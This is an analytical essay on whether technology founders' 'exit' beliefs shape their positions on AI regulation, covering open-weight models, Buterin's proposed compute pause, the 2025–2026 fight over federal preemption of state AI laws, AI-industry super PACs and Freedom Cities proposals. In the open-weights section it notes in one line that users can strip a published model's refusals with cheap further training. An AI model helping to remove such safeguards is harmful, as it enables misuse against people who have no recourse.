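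Marc Andreessen came closer to an exit argument in late 2024, when he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials in the Biden administration expected two or three big companies to run AI under close government control and had advised him not to fund AI start-ups. By his account, this helped push him towards Trump. If he described the plan correctly, it would have left customers with few suppliers and kept founders out of the market. Such a plan is also what an investor in start-ups would fear. Andreessen seems to stand by his Techno-Optimist Manifesto, since in January 2026 his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation about it.

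Srinivasan calls AI "polytheistic", meaning that many companies and countries will have strong models and none will have an all-powerful one. Each community could then use an AI that suits its values, much as each network state would have its own moral rule. Rival AIs would also limit the damage any one could do. On this view, a strict regulator might create the monopoly people fear by setting requirements that only a few companies can meet.

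So far he has described the market correctly, because several companies in more than one country train models of similar strength. But having many AIs does little to prevent misuse, since a criminal needs only one that will help him. The balance may not last either. Ethereum's developers have struggled constantly for years to stop any single piece of software or group from dominating the network. Drawing on that experience in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), a response to Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin worried that a balance among superintelligent AIs would be just as unstable.

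### Open weights as a form of exit

Most people use AI models that run on the supplier's computers. The supplier can raise the price, turn a customer away or retire the model, and a government can order it to do so. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Someone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without permission, train it further, and keep using it after the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind.

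In Hirschman's terms, a user of open-source AI can leave the supplier and keep the product. This is much like holding a bitcoin key rather than having a bank account, so it appeals to people who like crypto sovereignty. Armstrong made the connection in September 2023, when he wrote that AI should not be regulated and that the best protection was to decentralise it and make it open source.

Downloading an open model gives users some independence, but it is limited. Small models run on a laptop, but the largest open ones need servers that few households could afford, so many users would have to rent computers from a cloud company to run those. A downloaded model also doesn't improve by itself, so a user who wants a much better one has to wait for somebody to spend a lot of money training it and then decide to give it away.

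For everyone else, it is dangerous that no supplier controls a published model. If the model turns out to be good at helping people make weapons, nobody can recall the copies, and a user can remove its refusals with fairly cheap training. The people it might harm have no comparable way out. Closed models carry some of the same risks, but their suppliers can block a user or withdraw the model.

Support for open-weight models is poor evidence of exit beliefs, because people also support them for commercial reasons. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models partly because Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones. Start-ups and their investors want cheap models that the start-ups control. Exit beliefs help explain a person's support only when that person also wants governments to lose the power to switch a model off.

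### Buterin's case for defence and a pause

Buterin distrusts concentrated power about as much as Thiel does. In *My Techno-Optimism*, he expanded his earlier preference for defence over bans into a general programme that also includes secure software and tools for checking whether claims are true. The programme is a practical answer to Thiel's worry, because people who feel less vulnerable are less likely to accept a world state out of fear.

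He also opposed letting one organisation build superintelligent AI on everyone's behalf. In a series of Twitter polls, he asked his followers whether they would prefer to delay such AI by ten years or let a single group monopolise it. Most respondents chose delay in every poll, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. A cryptocurrency founder's followers do not represent the public, but their answers suggest that fear of monopoly can lead people to favour a pause.

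In January 2025, in *d/acc: One Year Later*, Vitalik Buterin proposed first making people legally liable for harm their AI causes. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new approval every week. Each approval would cover all the chips or none, so the bodies could not favour one country or company.

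Thiel would probably see Buterin's design as the beginning of the world state he fears. Somebody would have to find unregistered chips, and temporary powers often last. The design answers part of this objection, because the bodies could only stop large-scale computing for everyone, including their own governments, and would have no power over taxes or movement. Although both men dislike world government, they disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and whether a narrow power would stay narrow.

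### Musk, Altman and calls to slow down

In July 2024 Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X from California to Texas. A month later he wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The governor vetoed it. Musk had stayed interested in California, although Hirschman thought people usually lost interest in a place after leaving it. One likely reason is that the bill would have applied to his AI company wherever it was based, as long as it did business in California.

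Elon Musk's support for California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, may have been sincere, since he had warned about AI for a decade. But the bill would also have burdened OpenAI, which opposed it and which he was suing.

AI may have weakened Musk's belief in leaving Earth. Thiel told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that in 2024 Musk stopped believing a Mars colony could be a political project (UnHerd, 2025). Thiel said that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had told Musk that AI would follow him to Mars, and that the remark took years to sink in. Thiel's account is second-hand, but a superintelligent AI could leave people with nowhere to go, just as a world government could, so someone who values exit has a reason to fear both.

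Altman's views are weaker evidence, because his ties to exit projects are slight. In 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he and Musk both backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown. Backing such a call commits them to little until a government acts on it, and each of their companies would benefit if its competitors slowed down too. Their support still rules out any simple claim that people with ties to exit projects want AI developed as fast as possible.

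### When the government looks friendly

Some people in the movement lost interest in leaving once they liked the government. A reporter for The Point attended two network-state gatherings in Austin in spring 2025 and spoke to Nick Allen, who owned property in Próspera and was promoting new cities on American federal land. Allen seems to have seen exit mostly as a way to give his calls for change more force. He said its purpose was to make people recognise the need for change, and he thought the Trump administration now did. "Why exit? Why not remain?" he asked.

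People who decide to stay have more reason to care about American power. In April 2025 Lonsdale accused Srinivasan, a fellow backer of Pronomos, of "insane CCP thinking" in a group chat for refusing to join in the others' hostility to China. Both men described the exchange as friendly. Disconnect, a newsletter very critical of the industry, presented it as a sign of a growing split between investors who want to arm the American state and those who want to escape it. Its main example of someone who changed sides is Thiel, who now has a large stake in a defence contractor.

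Nationalist and exit-minded technologists should want different things from AI policy. Someone who thinks America must beat China will want the government to help American developers and keep advanced chips away from Chinese ones, while someone who hopes to leave every existing state has much less reason to care which country wins. Yet a nationalist can also fear a world state. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* discusses Thiel's warning about a single state that promises total safety.

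### What technology founders believe

The best survey of the wider group is *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), by David Broockman, Neil Malhotra and Gregory Ferenstein. It compares the views of more than 600 founders and executives of technology companies with those of large campaign donors and the general public on taxes, welfare, trade, social questions and the regulation of business.

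The founders were unusual among rich Americans. They mostly supported redistribution, and about four in five favoured universal health care even if it meant higher taxes. Their views on regulation were much closer to those of Republican donors. Most thought it was too hard for companies to dismiss workers, and they wanted trade unions to have less influence. Only about a quarter said they would like a government limited to defence and policing, compared with most Republican donors.

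Self-interest did not seem to explain all of this. In a separate survey of Stanford students, computer science students were already more sceptical of regulation than biology students, although few of them could have had companies to protect. People with these views may be more likely to go into technology.

The survey provides a comparison group for exit-minded founders. Hostility to regulation was common among founders who were willing to pay high taxes for a large welfare state, which is close to the opposite of what *The Sovereign Individual* recommended. An exit-minded founder's opposition to an AI bill may therefore reflect the common opinion of his profession rather than his belief in exit.

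However, the researchers asked their questions before ChatGPT and before any law on frontier models, and many prominent founders have since moved to the right. They also didn't ask whether anyone wanted to found or join a new country. More recent surveys have mostly covered AI researchers' views on the future of the technology. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for example, Katja Grace and colleagues found that about 70 percent of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority. Those respondents may not support a law, and few of the researchers surveyed run companies. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have covered founders' views on both AI rules and exit.

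### How far exit beliefs predict a view on AI rules

People who support exit projects are fairly likely to oppose a permanent world authority over AI. Even Buterin, who would accept a worldwide pause, designed it so that the bodies in charge would have almost no other powers. But many people with no interest in exit also dislike world government.

Exit beliefs don't reliably predict someone's view of national or state AI laws. Among people with strong records of supporting exit, Thiel and Srinivasan are hostile to AI regulation, while Buterin accepts a good deal of it. The difference seems to come mainly from how dangerous they think AI is. There are too few such people to separate the effect of exit beliefs from the effects of wealth, friendship and general libertarianism.

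Neither Thiel in his lectures nor Andreessen in his manifesto treats a strict AI law as a useful experiment that other places can decline to copy, though competition between governments depends on their laws being different. Srinivasan's theory does allow for such differences, because a startup society can have stricter rules than any existing country.

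## Lobbying on AI rules: exit beliefs against commercial interest

For several years, American states have been trying out different laws on chatbots, hiring software and frontier AI models, and since 2025 much of the industry has asked Congress to stop them. This campaign for federal preemption is a good place to look for the influence of exit beliefs because some of its donors have funded exit projects, yet its aim is close to the opposite of what exit theorists recommend.

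### From a ten-year bar to a White House framework

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a report from a left-leaning advocacy group, lists the exceptions. States could still have enforced criminal laws, laws that treat AI like any other technology, and laws meant mainly to remove obstacles to AI or speed up its permits. A state could therefore have competed for AI companies by loosening its rules but not by tightening them. The clause would not have replaced the suspended state laws with federal safety rules.

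The ban also covered cities and counties, the governments Tiebout had in mind. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned that it would weaken their control over data centre construction and operation. Center for American Progress Action thinks it would also have blocked special taxes and power charges for data centres, because the bill's definition of an AI system included hardware and utilities. But the clause doesn't mention data centres, so a court might have read it more narrowly.

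On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Supporters revived the ban that November, when Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* recalled that every Democrat and all but one Republican had opposed it. The supporters failed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and in December Trump issued his executive order instead. The order prepared lawsuits against state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration found onerous.

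"We have to be unified. China is unified," Trump said at the signing, in remarks that the blog The Greek Courier (2026) reproduced. He added that China has one vote, President Xi's. A believer in jurisdictional competition would normally consider that a weakness for China.

In a framework published in March 2026, the White House urged Congress to set a single national standard for AI and make it easier to build data centres. Three Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Spencer Cox of Utah, resisted the administration's efforts to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* (2026). Other Republicans agreed with the White House, including the speaker of Florida's House, who wanted to leave AI to the federal government. DeSantis's proposed "AI Bill of Rights" stalled in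 that chamber. In Utah the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia defied it for months and still won his contest for a state Senate seat in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

By then supporters of preemption in Congress were asking for less. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would displace state AI laws for three years instead of ten. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

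As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a preemption law, so the state laws stand unless a court strikes them down. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested each federal move since the December order, argues that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). It is right that a president cannot do so alone. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only if Congress has given it that power, and no agency clearly has such power over AI models.

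Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Such a standard would probably be stricter than anything the House considered in 2025, and Trump could veto it.

### Leading the Future and its model

The industry's main election group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It started in August 2025 with about $100 million in money and pledges, and it supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to federal filings cited in *Here's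 how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The group passes money to one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Late in the campaign, its backers added a third for candidates who favour data centres. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network said it had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. Outsiders cannot fully check that figure because it includes affiliated groups, one of which, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

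The founders of Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and hired from it. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was also a spokesman for Fairshake (Fortune, 2025). Fairshake ran advertisements against candidates who opposed cryptocurrency, or for their opponents. In 2024 it spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio, and $10 million against Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate in California. Both lost, and The Argument, a political magazine, says the example probably made many other candidates hesitate.

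The cryptocurrency industry had already moved from trying to escape government to lobbying it, as AI investors are now doing. May's manifesto promised a technology that would put trade beyond the reach of governments. A generation later, the industry built on that technology had become one of the largest corporate spenders in American elections, and it wanted Congress to pass laws that would bring its products into ordinary finance. White (2026) calculated in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that the industry's super PACs spent $170.5 million in 2026, about three-quarters of it to help Republicans.

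### What the money bought

Leading the Future's most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026, where it spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI rules (Fortune, 2026). If the spending was meant to warn other legislators against such rules, the result made that warning unclear, because the winner supported them too.

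The network became more cautious after that. A few days before the November election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance researchers told Sledge that the industry had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and feared for their jobs.

Leading the Future lost its biggest bet on a competitive race. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, but her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. On the same day, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports these figures and notes that Altman had said in October that AI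 money in politics was clearly not working. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

Fairshake also did badly, winning only 10 of 18 competitive races according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). It claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but that count included safe seats, and White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite. Brown returned to the Senate although the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

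These results don't show that the money backfired. Democrats did well across the country, and most of the money in close races supported Republicans, many of whom would have lost anyway. Public First also backed some Republicans who lost. A political spending group can also influence Congress without winning many close races if members with safe seats vote its way to keep it from spending against them. But this works only while members believe the threat, and they have less reason to believe it than they did in 2024.

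### The opposing money

Public First also has one arm for each party. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a related nonprofit. The nonprofit opposes federal efforts to freeze state rules without adequate federal safeguards. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to opponents of regulation (WYSU, 2026). It barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the super PAC network.

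Public First gets a larger share of its funding from a nonprofit that keeps its donors' names private than Leading the Future does. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First for this, although Anthropic disclosed its own gift. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both sides as part of the same problem. It counts more than $180 million from a small group of companies and individuals, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, and argues that such sums drown out everyone else.

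The two networks are closer on policy than their attacks suggest. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. Vlasto said after the New York primary that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The networks differ mainly over whether states should keep their own laws until Congress acts.

### One rule instead of fifty

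Tiebout's argument needs governments whose rules differ, and the ten-year bar would have let states differ in only one direction.

A believer in exit has one respectable argument for preemption. Developers rarely build a separate version of a model for each state, so a Californian rule about how a company develops its models can change what Texans receive. The Texans did not vote for the rule and cannot avoid it by staying in Texas. Tiebout's model assumes that such spillovers do not occur. But the argument supports a narrow law that stops each state from governing development elsewhere while leaving it free to regulate how people use AI within its borders. The House clause went much further because it also covered automated decisions, so a state could not have enforced special rules for the software that local employers used on local applicants.

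#### Slobodian's explanation

Quinn Slobodian, a historian of exit movements, argued in Project Syndicate in June 2024 that leading technology libertarians oppose the state only until it starts to enrich them. He calls them "techno-contractors". His evidence is mostly biographical. Srinivasan deleted his Twitter history in early 2017, when Trump's team was considering him to run the FDA. Thiel spoke at the Republican convention seven years after calling for an escape from politics, and Palantir came to earn nearly half its revenue from governments. Andreessen's manifesto praised free markets while his firm was spending more on lobbying than other venture funds and backing companies that pursue defence contracts. Slobodian also cites Thiel's 2020 preface to *The Sovereign Individual*, which named two developments the book had missed, the rise of China and progress in AI. Slobodian thinks both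 made a strong state look more useful.

He wrote this about a year before the House passed the ten-year bar, so the preemption campaign is a fair test of his argument. Once investors had friends in Washington, they asked the federal government to overrule the states, much as he would have expected. His argument also implies that the same people will go back to favoring states' rights, or exit, if the federal government turns against them. The Congress that meets in January 2027 may provide a test of this.

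His weakest case is Srinivasan, who did not get the FDA job and only later published his book and started Network School. Selling to the government doesn't determine a company's view of preemption either. Anthropic accepted a US defence contract in 2025 and then funded the campaign against freezing state laws.

#### Less regulation by any route

Alternatively, the donors may never have changed their minds, and may always have wanted less regulation while caring little which level of government provided it. If so, we should expect them to fight strict laws at any level, let states loosen their rules, and turn against a federal standard if it becomes demanding.

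The record closely fits this account. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047 in California with a campaign that, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, made many false and misleading claims. Later that year Andreessen complained about federal control of AI under Biden. By 2026 he was paying for a campaign to give the federal government control, under a president he had supported. The exceptions in the House clause, which protected state laws that helped AI companies, also fit this account and are hard to justify on any other.

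Nobody has yet seen how Leading the Future would respond to a federal law with strict duties and real penalties. If it supported one, Vlasto's talk of strong guardrails would be more credible than this explanation implies.

#### Protecting small firms

The industry says it lobbies because fifty sets of state rules would slow everyone down and hurt small companies most, since they cannot pay lawyers to follow every state. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) links the two men's donations to this worry about a growing patchwork of rules. Investors in start-ups have good reason to share it. A company with ten employees that sells hiring software across the country may well find that three states require three different audits.

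If the campaign's main motive were to protect small firms from differing state laws, it should most strongly oppose laws that burden those firms and be fairly relaxed about laws that exempt them. It should also accept a strict national rule as readily as a lenient one, since either would make the rules uniform. The campaign's decision to target Bores is evidence against this motive. The RAISE Act, like SB 53, covers only developers of very large models, and almost no start-up will train a model that size. Some start-ups build products on one and might pay a little more if the developer's costs rose, but that is a weak reason to spend over $8 million on a primary. The ten-year bar also protected OpenAI and Google as fully as it protected any small company.

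The small-firm argument therefore applies fairly well to some state laws but poorly to the frontier laws that Leading the Future fought hardest. A general wish for less regulation explains more of the campaign than either a loss of faith in exit or concern for start-ups. Slobodian's account helps explain Thiel and perhaps Andreessen, whose language about the state changed.

### Donors with exit ties and donors without them

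If exit beliefs had shaped the campaign, donors who support exit projects should behave differently from donors with similar investments who do not.

| Donor | Known tie to exit projects | Stake in AI | Political money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Investor in Pronomos | His firm owns shares in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral | $25 million to Leading the Future |
| Horowitz | None | The same firm | $25 million to Leading the Future |
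| Greg and Anna Brockman | None | He is president of OpenAI | $25 million to Leading the Future |
| Joe Lonsdale | Backer of Pronomos | Co-founder of Palantir | Early backer of Leading the Future |
| Ron Conway | None | Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Early backer of Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | None among its founders | Frontier developer | $20 million to Public First Action, not for elections |
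| Amodei | None | Chief executive of Anthropic | $1 million to Public First |

Andreessen and Horowitz offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because they run the same firm and hold much the same investments. Only Andreessen has a known interest in exit, yet they gave the same amount. The Brockmans, who have no known tie to any exit project, matched their contributions. Moore (2025) recalls in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that Conway, a Democratic donor, had been furious with his allies at Fairshake a year before. He still joined a group that copied Fairshake.

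Thiel and Srinivasan, whose commitment to exit is much better documented than Andreessen's, are not among Leading the Future's principal announced donors. Buterin's largest gift went to an institute that campaigns for stricter limits on AI. A second group that supports Trump's AI agenda, Innovation Council Action, has a longer list of reported donors, including Musk and the Winklevoss twins, who founded a cryptocurrency exchange (Stan, 2026, in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Musk's proposed colony on Mars connects him to exit loosely at most.

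Seven donors are too few for statistical analysis, and Horowitz may simply have followed his partner. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if exit ties made no difference. Financial interest does not fully explain the donations either, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and funded opposite sides. Anthropic's critics reply that the rules it supports would burden its competitors but add little to its own costs, since it already follows them. Its executives also seem to consider AI more dangerous than Leading the Future's donors do, so either commercial advantage or concern about safety could explain its donation.

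The campaign suggests that developers cannot easily escape state AI rules by relocating. Hirschman thought that owners of capital turn to voice when they have nowhere else to go. If a developer could escape SB 53 by moving to Austin, it would have much less reason to spend tens of millions of dollars trying to influence Congress.

### The warning that development will go elsewhere

Supporters of preemption also argue that strict rules at home will shift AI development to other countries. OpenAI made this case in a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, which was preparing a national AI plan. It counted the "regulatory arbitrage" created by individual American states' AI laws among China's advantages in the AI race. It also warned that China would gain if American developers could not train on copyrighted works. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government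 that would relieve companies of the state rules.

OpenAI's use of the term is unusual. Regulatory arbitrage normally means that a company arranges its own activity to come under lighter rules. In OpenAI's account, American companies stay where they are and slow down, while Chinese companies that were never subject to American state law catch up. The argument is therefore about national rivalry and has little connection to exit. It also applies to any strict rules, not only state ones, since an equally strict federal law would slow American companies just as much.

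OpenAI has also threatened exit in the ordinary sense of leaving a market. In May 2023 Altman said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI still sells there.

Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the fullest reply to the argument about rivalry. He teaches law in China, at Peking University, and calls the position he opposes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI's submission, which warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", as an example. He sets aside the question of whether a race exists and asks whether deregulation would deliver what its supporters promise:

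- A lasting lead. Abiri answers that AI capabilities spread too fast for one. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.
- Faster innovation. He thinks clear rules often help, because companies hold back when they don't know what they may be liable for. He argues that environmental standards did not kill the car industry and instead produced Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.
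- Better national security. He expects the reverse. Deregulation would make cyberattacks and propaganda easier in the near term, spread the ability to make biological weapons after that, and eventually lead companies to deploy systems that nobody can control.

If every country reasons like OpenAI, he concludes, they will all deregulate and all be less safe.

Abiri's evidence about the gap between American and Chinese models is real but supports less than he wants. It is a good reason to doubt that a burst of speed now would give the United States a permanent lead. But the best Chinese models are still some months behind in late 2026, and with a gap that small, a delay of a few months is enough to lose the lead. Someone who thinks it matters a great deal who develops advanced AI first, perhaps because it will speed up further research, could accept all of Abiri's figures and worry more about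 delay.

The comparison with cars is weaker. Emissions rules helped Tesla because they let it sell credits to other carmakers, which in effect subsidized the product regulators wanted. A safety rule for AI might create a market for testing and for more secure models, but it would not obviously produce more capable ones. The economic research on environmental rules that Abiri cites supports his argument better, since one review found that the rules' effects on competitiveness were generally small.

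Abiri's conclusion about mutual deregulation also depends on the other two steps. If a country gained by deregulating no matter what its rivals did, every country would deregulate, even if each wished that none had, and telling one of them to stop would be poor advice. Abiri therefore has to show that deregulation hurts the country that does it. Whether it does depends mostly on how much a given rule slows developers down and how much danger it removes.

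His argument is the stronger one for the laws that American states have actually passed. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks before the law required them. This paperwork seems unlikely to let China overtake these companies, and OpenAI's submission did not estimate the delay.

OpenAI's warning would be more persuasive against a rule that caused long delays, such as government approval before every release or a compulsory wait between models. Either could take months, and studies of car emissions offer little guidance on how such rules would affect the race with China. Yet Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has not treated every delay as helping China. Eighteen months after the submission, he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

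## Special zones inside the United States: Freedom Cities, sandboxes and federal land

While Próspera fought the Honduran government, some of its staff and supporters were asking Washington for zones inside the United States. Donald Trump had given them an opening in a March 2023 campaign video, when he proposed a contest to charter up to ten new cities on federal land. The Blaze's *What are freedom cities, and when will you live in one?* transcribes the video, which also covered flying cars and a new baby boom. Trump promised these Freedom Cities an "ultra-streamlined federal regulatory framework," according to PolitiFact, but said little about which rules he would streamline.

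People who moved to a Freedom City would still be Americans living under the US Constitution, but they would be exempt from the surrounding state's laws and, in the more ambitious versions, from most federal regulation. Promoters can get these exemptions only by persuading Congress or the president, so the plan depends on political voice from the start.

### The promoters

NeWay Capital, the investment firm of Próspera's co-founder Erick Brimen, created the Freedom Cities Coalition to lobby for the idea. Wired reported in March 2025 that "startup city" groups said they were meeting Trump officials. Próspera's chief of staff, Trey Goff, told the magazine, "The energy in DC is absolutely electric" (quoted in Richards 2025, an article in an activist newspaper in Grand Junction, Colorado). Nick Allen, the Próspera property owner who had asked "Why exit?" in Austin, helped found a second group,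 the Frontier Foundation, which works with the Charter Cities Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

The Colorado Sun (2025) describes the coalition as backed by Thiel, Andreessen and Altman. Weiß's *Unregulated tech tests* presents the cities as these men's vision of the future. The documented connection is their reported, indirect stakes in Próspera, which are weak evidence that any of them supports the campaign.

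The campaign is fairly good evidence that Goff and Allen hold exit beliefs. Both had ties to Próspera before they came to Washington, and they want new jurisdictions rather than just lighter laws everywhere. Próspera also has a commercial motive, since a company that has already run a zone would be well placed to run another.

### The legal routes

Promoters have suggested three ways to create the cities. Two or more states could sign a compact setting up a shared zone and ask Congress to approve it. The president could create each city by executive order. This would be quick, but an order cannot suspend a statute, and the next president could revoke it. Congress could also pass a law to create the cities.

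Tom W. Bell, a law professor at Chapman University, drafted such a law, the Freedom Cities Act. Most state law still applies on ordinary federal land, such as Bureau of Land Management desert. It mostly does not apply on federal enclaves, which include many military bases, but creating an enclave usually requires the state's consent. Bell relies instead on the Constitution's property clause, which lets Congress make the rules for land the government owns. A city also needs private owners, but the clause would no longer cover land that the government sold outright. Bell would therefore split the title through a trust, so that the government would keep owning the land and setting the rules while companies and residents held a title of their own.

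Bloomberg Government's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* (2025) lists the federal laws that would not apply in Freedom Cities, including the tax code, the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act, the Affordable Care Act and the main laws on wages and workplace safety. Richards quotes softer wording from the draft, under which federal laws could be "waived, modified or adjusted". The secretaries of Commerce, Treasury and the Interior would govern the cities and choose the developers, who, according to Dwell's *“Freedom Cities” Won’t Solve the Housing Crisis*, would "establish, operate, and maintain" them. Andrew Mergen, who teaches environmental law at Harvard, told Bloomberg Government that Congress has often exempted projects from environmental statutes and could do so here, though on a much larger scale. His answer leaves open whether Congress could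 also override state law.

Lutter (2025), in *Freedom Cities*, a paper for the Charter Cities Institute, which he directs, proposed something milder. The heads of existing agencies would decide which of their own rules to relax:

- The FDA would cut one to two years from early drug trials and accept approvals from European and Japanese regulators.
- The Federal Aviation Administration would approve long-distance drone flights in under three months instead of up to a year.
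- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would limit reviews of small reactors to 12 to 18 months, where some designs have waited more than ten years.

Lutter would also waive the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. He would let private landowners and existing towns opt in, and he names "regulatory arbitrage" as one of the attractions of building in Utah.

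None of these changes concerns the safety of AI models, and there is no general federal law on that subject to waive. An AI company would get electricity, faster construction and, in Lutter's plan, a 30 percent tax credit for research. It might also avoid some state laws. At the Presidio, a federal park in San Francisco and one of Lutter's sites, a developer could avoid California's planning rules. SB 53 would probably still apply if the developer had customers elsewhere in the state.

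### What had become law by December 2026

Congress has passed no law on Freedom Cities, and nobody has started building one. Headley's *Despite some outside activity, Trump hasn’t moved to advance ‘freedom cities’* (2026) found no current bill mentioning them in the congressional database in February, and no sign that Trump had spoken of them since 2023. The Frontier Foundation told Headley that drafts were circulating and that "This promise will be fulfilled." A person familiar with the talks told NOTUS that the idea seemed dormant, and a senior White House official replied "I don't know… I'd like to" when NOTUS asked about it (*Trump Moved Aggressively to Fulfill Some Campaign Promises. Others Are Still Waiting*, 2026). Promoters then pressed for the first sites to be announced on 4 July, the country's 250th birthday.

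Several measures have similar names or aims but are not Freedom Cities proposals. The Freedom to Build Act, U.S. Senate's *S. 4265* (2026), would only have the housing department give certain localities a special designation. In November the Interior Department announced plans to sell federal land but did not specify which land it might sell to states or tribes, according to Planetizen's *Trump administration formally announces intend to sell federal land* (2026). On 3 December Trump signed a law that shortens environmental reviews for energy projects (News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026)). If anything, this law weakens the case for Freedom Cities, because slow reviews were among the promoters' best arguments for a special zone and Congress has now started to shorten them for everyone.

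### Homes, jobs and neighbours

The best argument for the cities is probably housing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Freedom Cities* (2025) points out that the United States has not founded a major new city since Irvine, California, in 1971, and puts the national shortage at four to eight million homes. Western states have expensive housing and large areas of empty federal land. The institute identified a site of about 155 square miles near Grand Junction that could hold 370,000 people.

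However, a shortage of land may not be the main obstacle. Phil Chang, a commissioner in Deschutes County, Oregon, another proposed location, told Bloomberg Government that the obstacles to building there are the need for pipes and roads, the price of materials and a lack of construction workers. A Freedom City would need even more pipes, roads, materials and workers, since it would start with none. Another commissioner in the county thought the idea could work.

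Lutter's forecast of about 770,000 jobs from ten cities is too high on its own assumptions because it counts some indirect jobs twice. He estimates 300,000 jobs from building houses and 155,000 from energy projects, and says both figures include indirect jobs, such as those at suppliers. He then treats both figures as direct jobs and adds 50 percent for indirect ones.

Supporters also expect the cities to produce evidence. Bell calls them "small safely-contained experiments in governance". Regulators could learn more from relaxed drug rules in an American city than they have from Próspera's clinics, because in Lutter's version the FDA would have agreed to the trial and would have reason to study the results. But effects such as pollution would spread beyond the cities. Bell answers that people harmed by it would have grounds to complain. It isn't obvious what law they would sue under if neither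 state law nor the Clean Water Act applies inside the city.

Accountability inside the city is weak as well. The draft would apparently bar residents from voting in state elections. In 1970 the Supreme Court required Maryland to let residents of a federal enclave vote because the state's laws and taxes still affected them. That argument would be much weaker for residents of a Freedom City. Bell's design resembles Romer's in that the three secretaries answer to a president elected by voters elsewhere. This is more accountability than Próspera offered, though a cabinet secretary is unlikely to spend much time on one town's complaints about its landlord.

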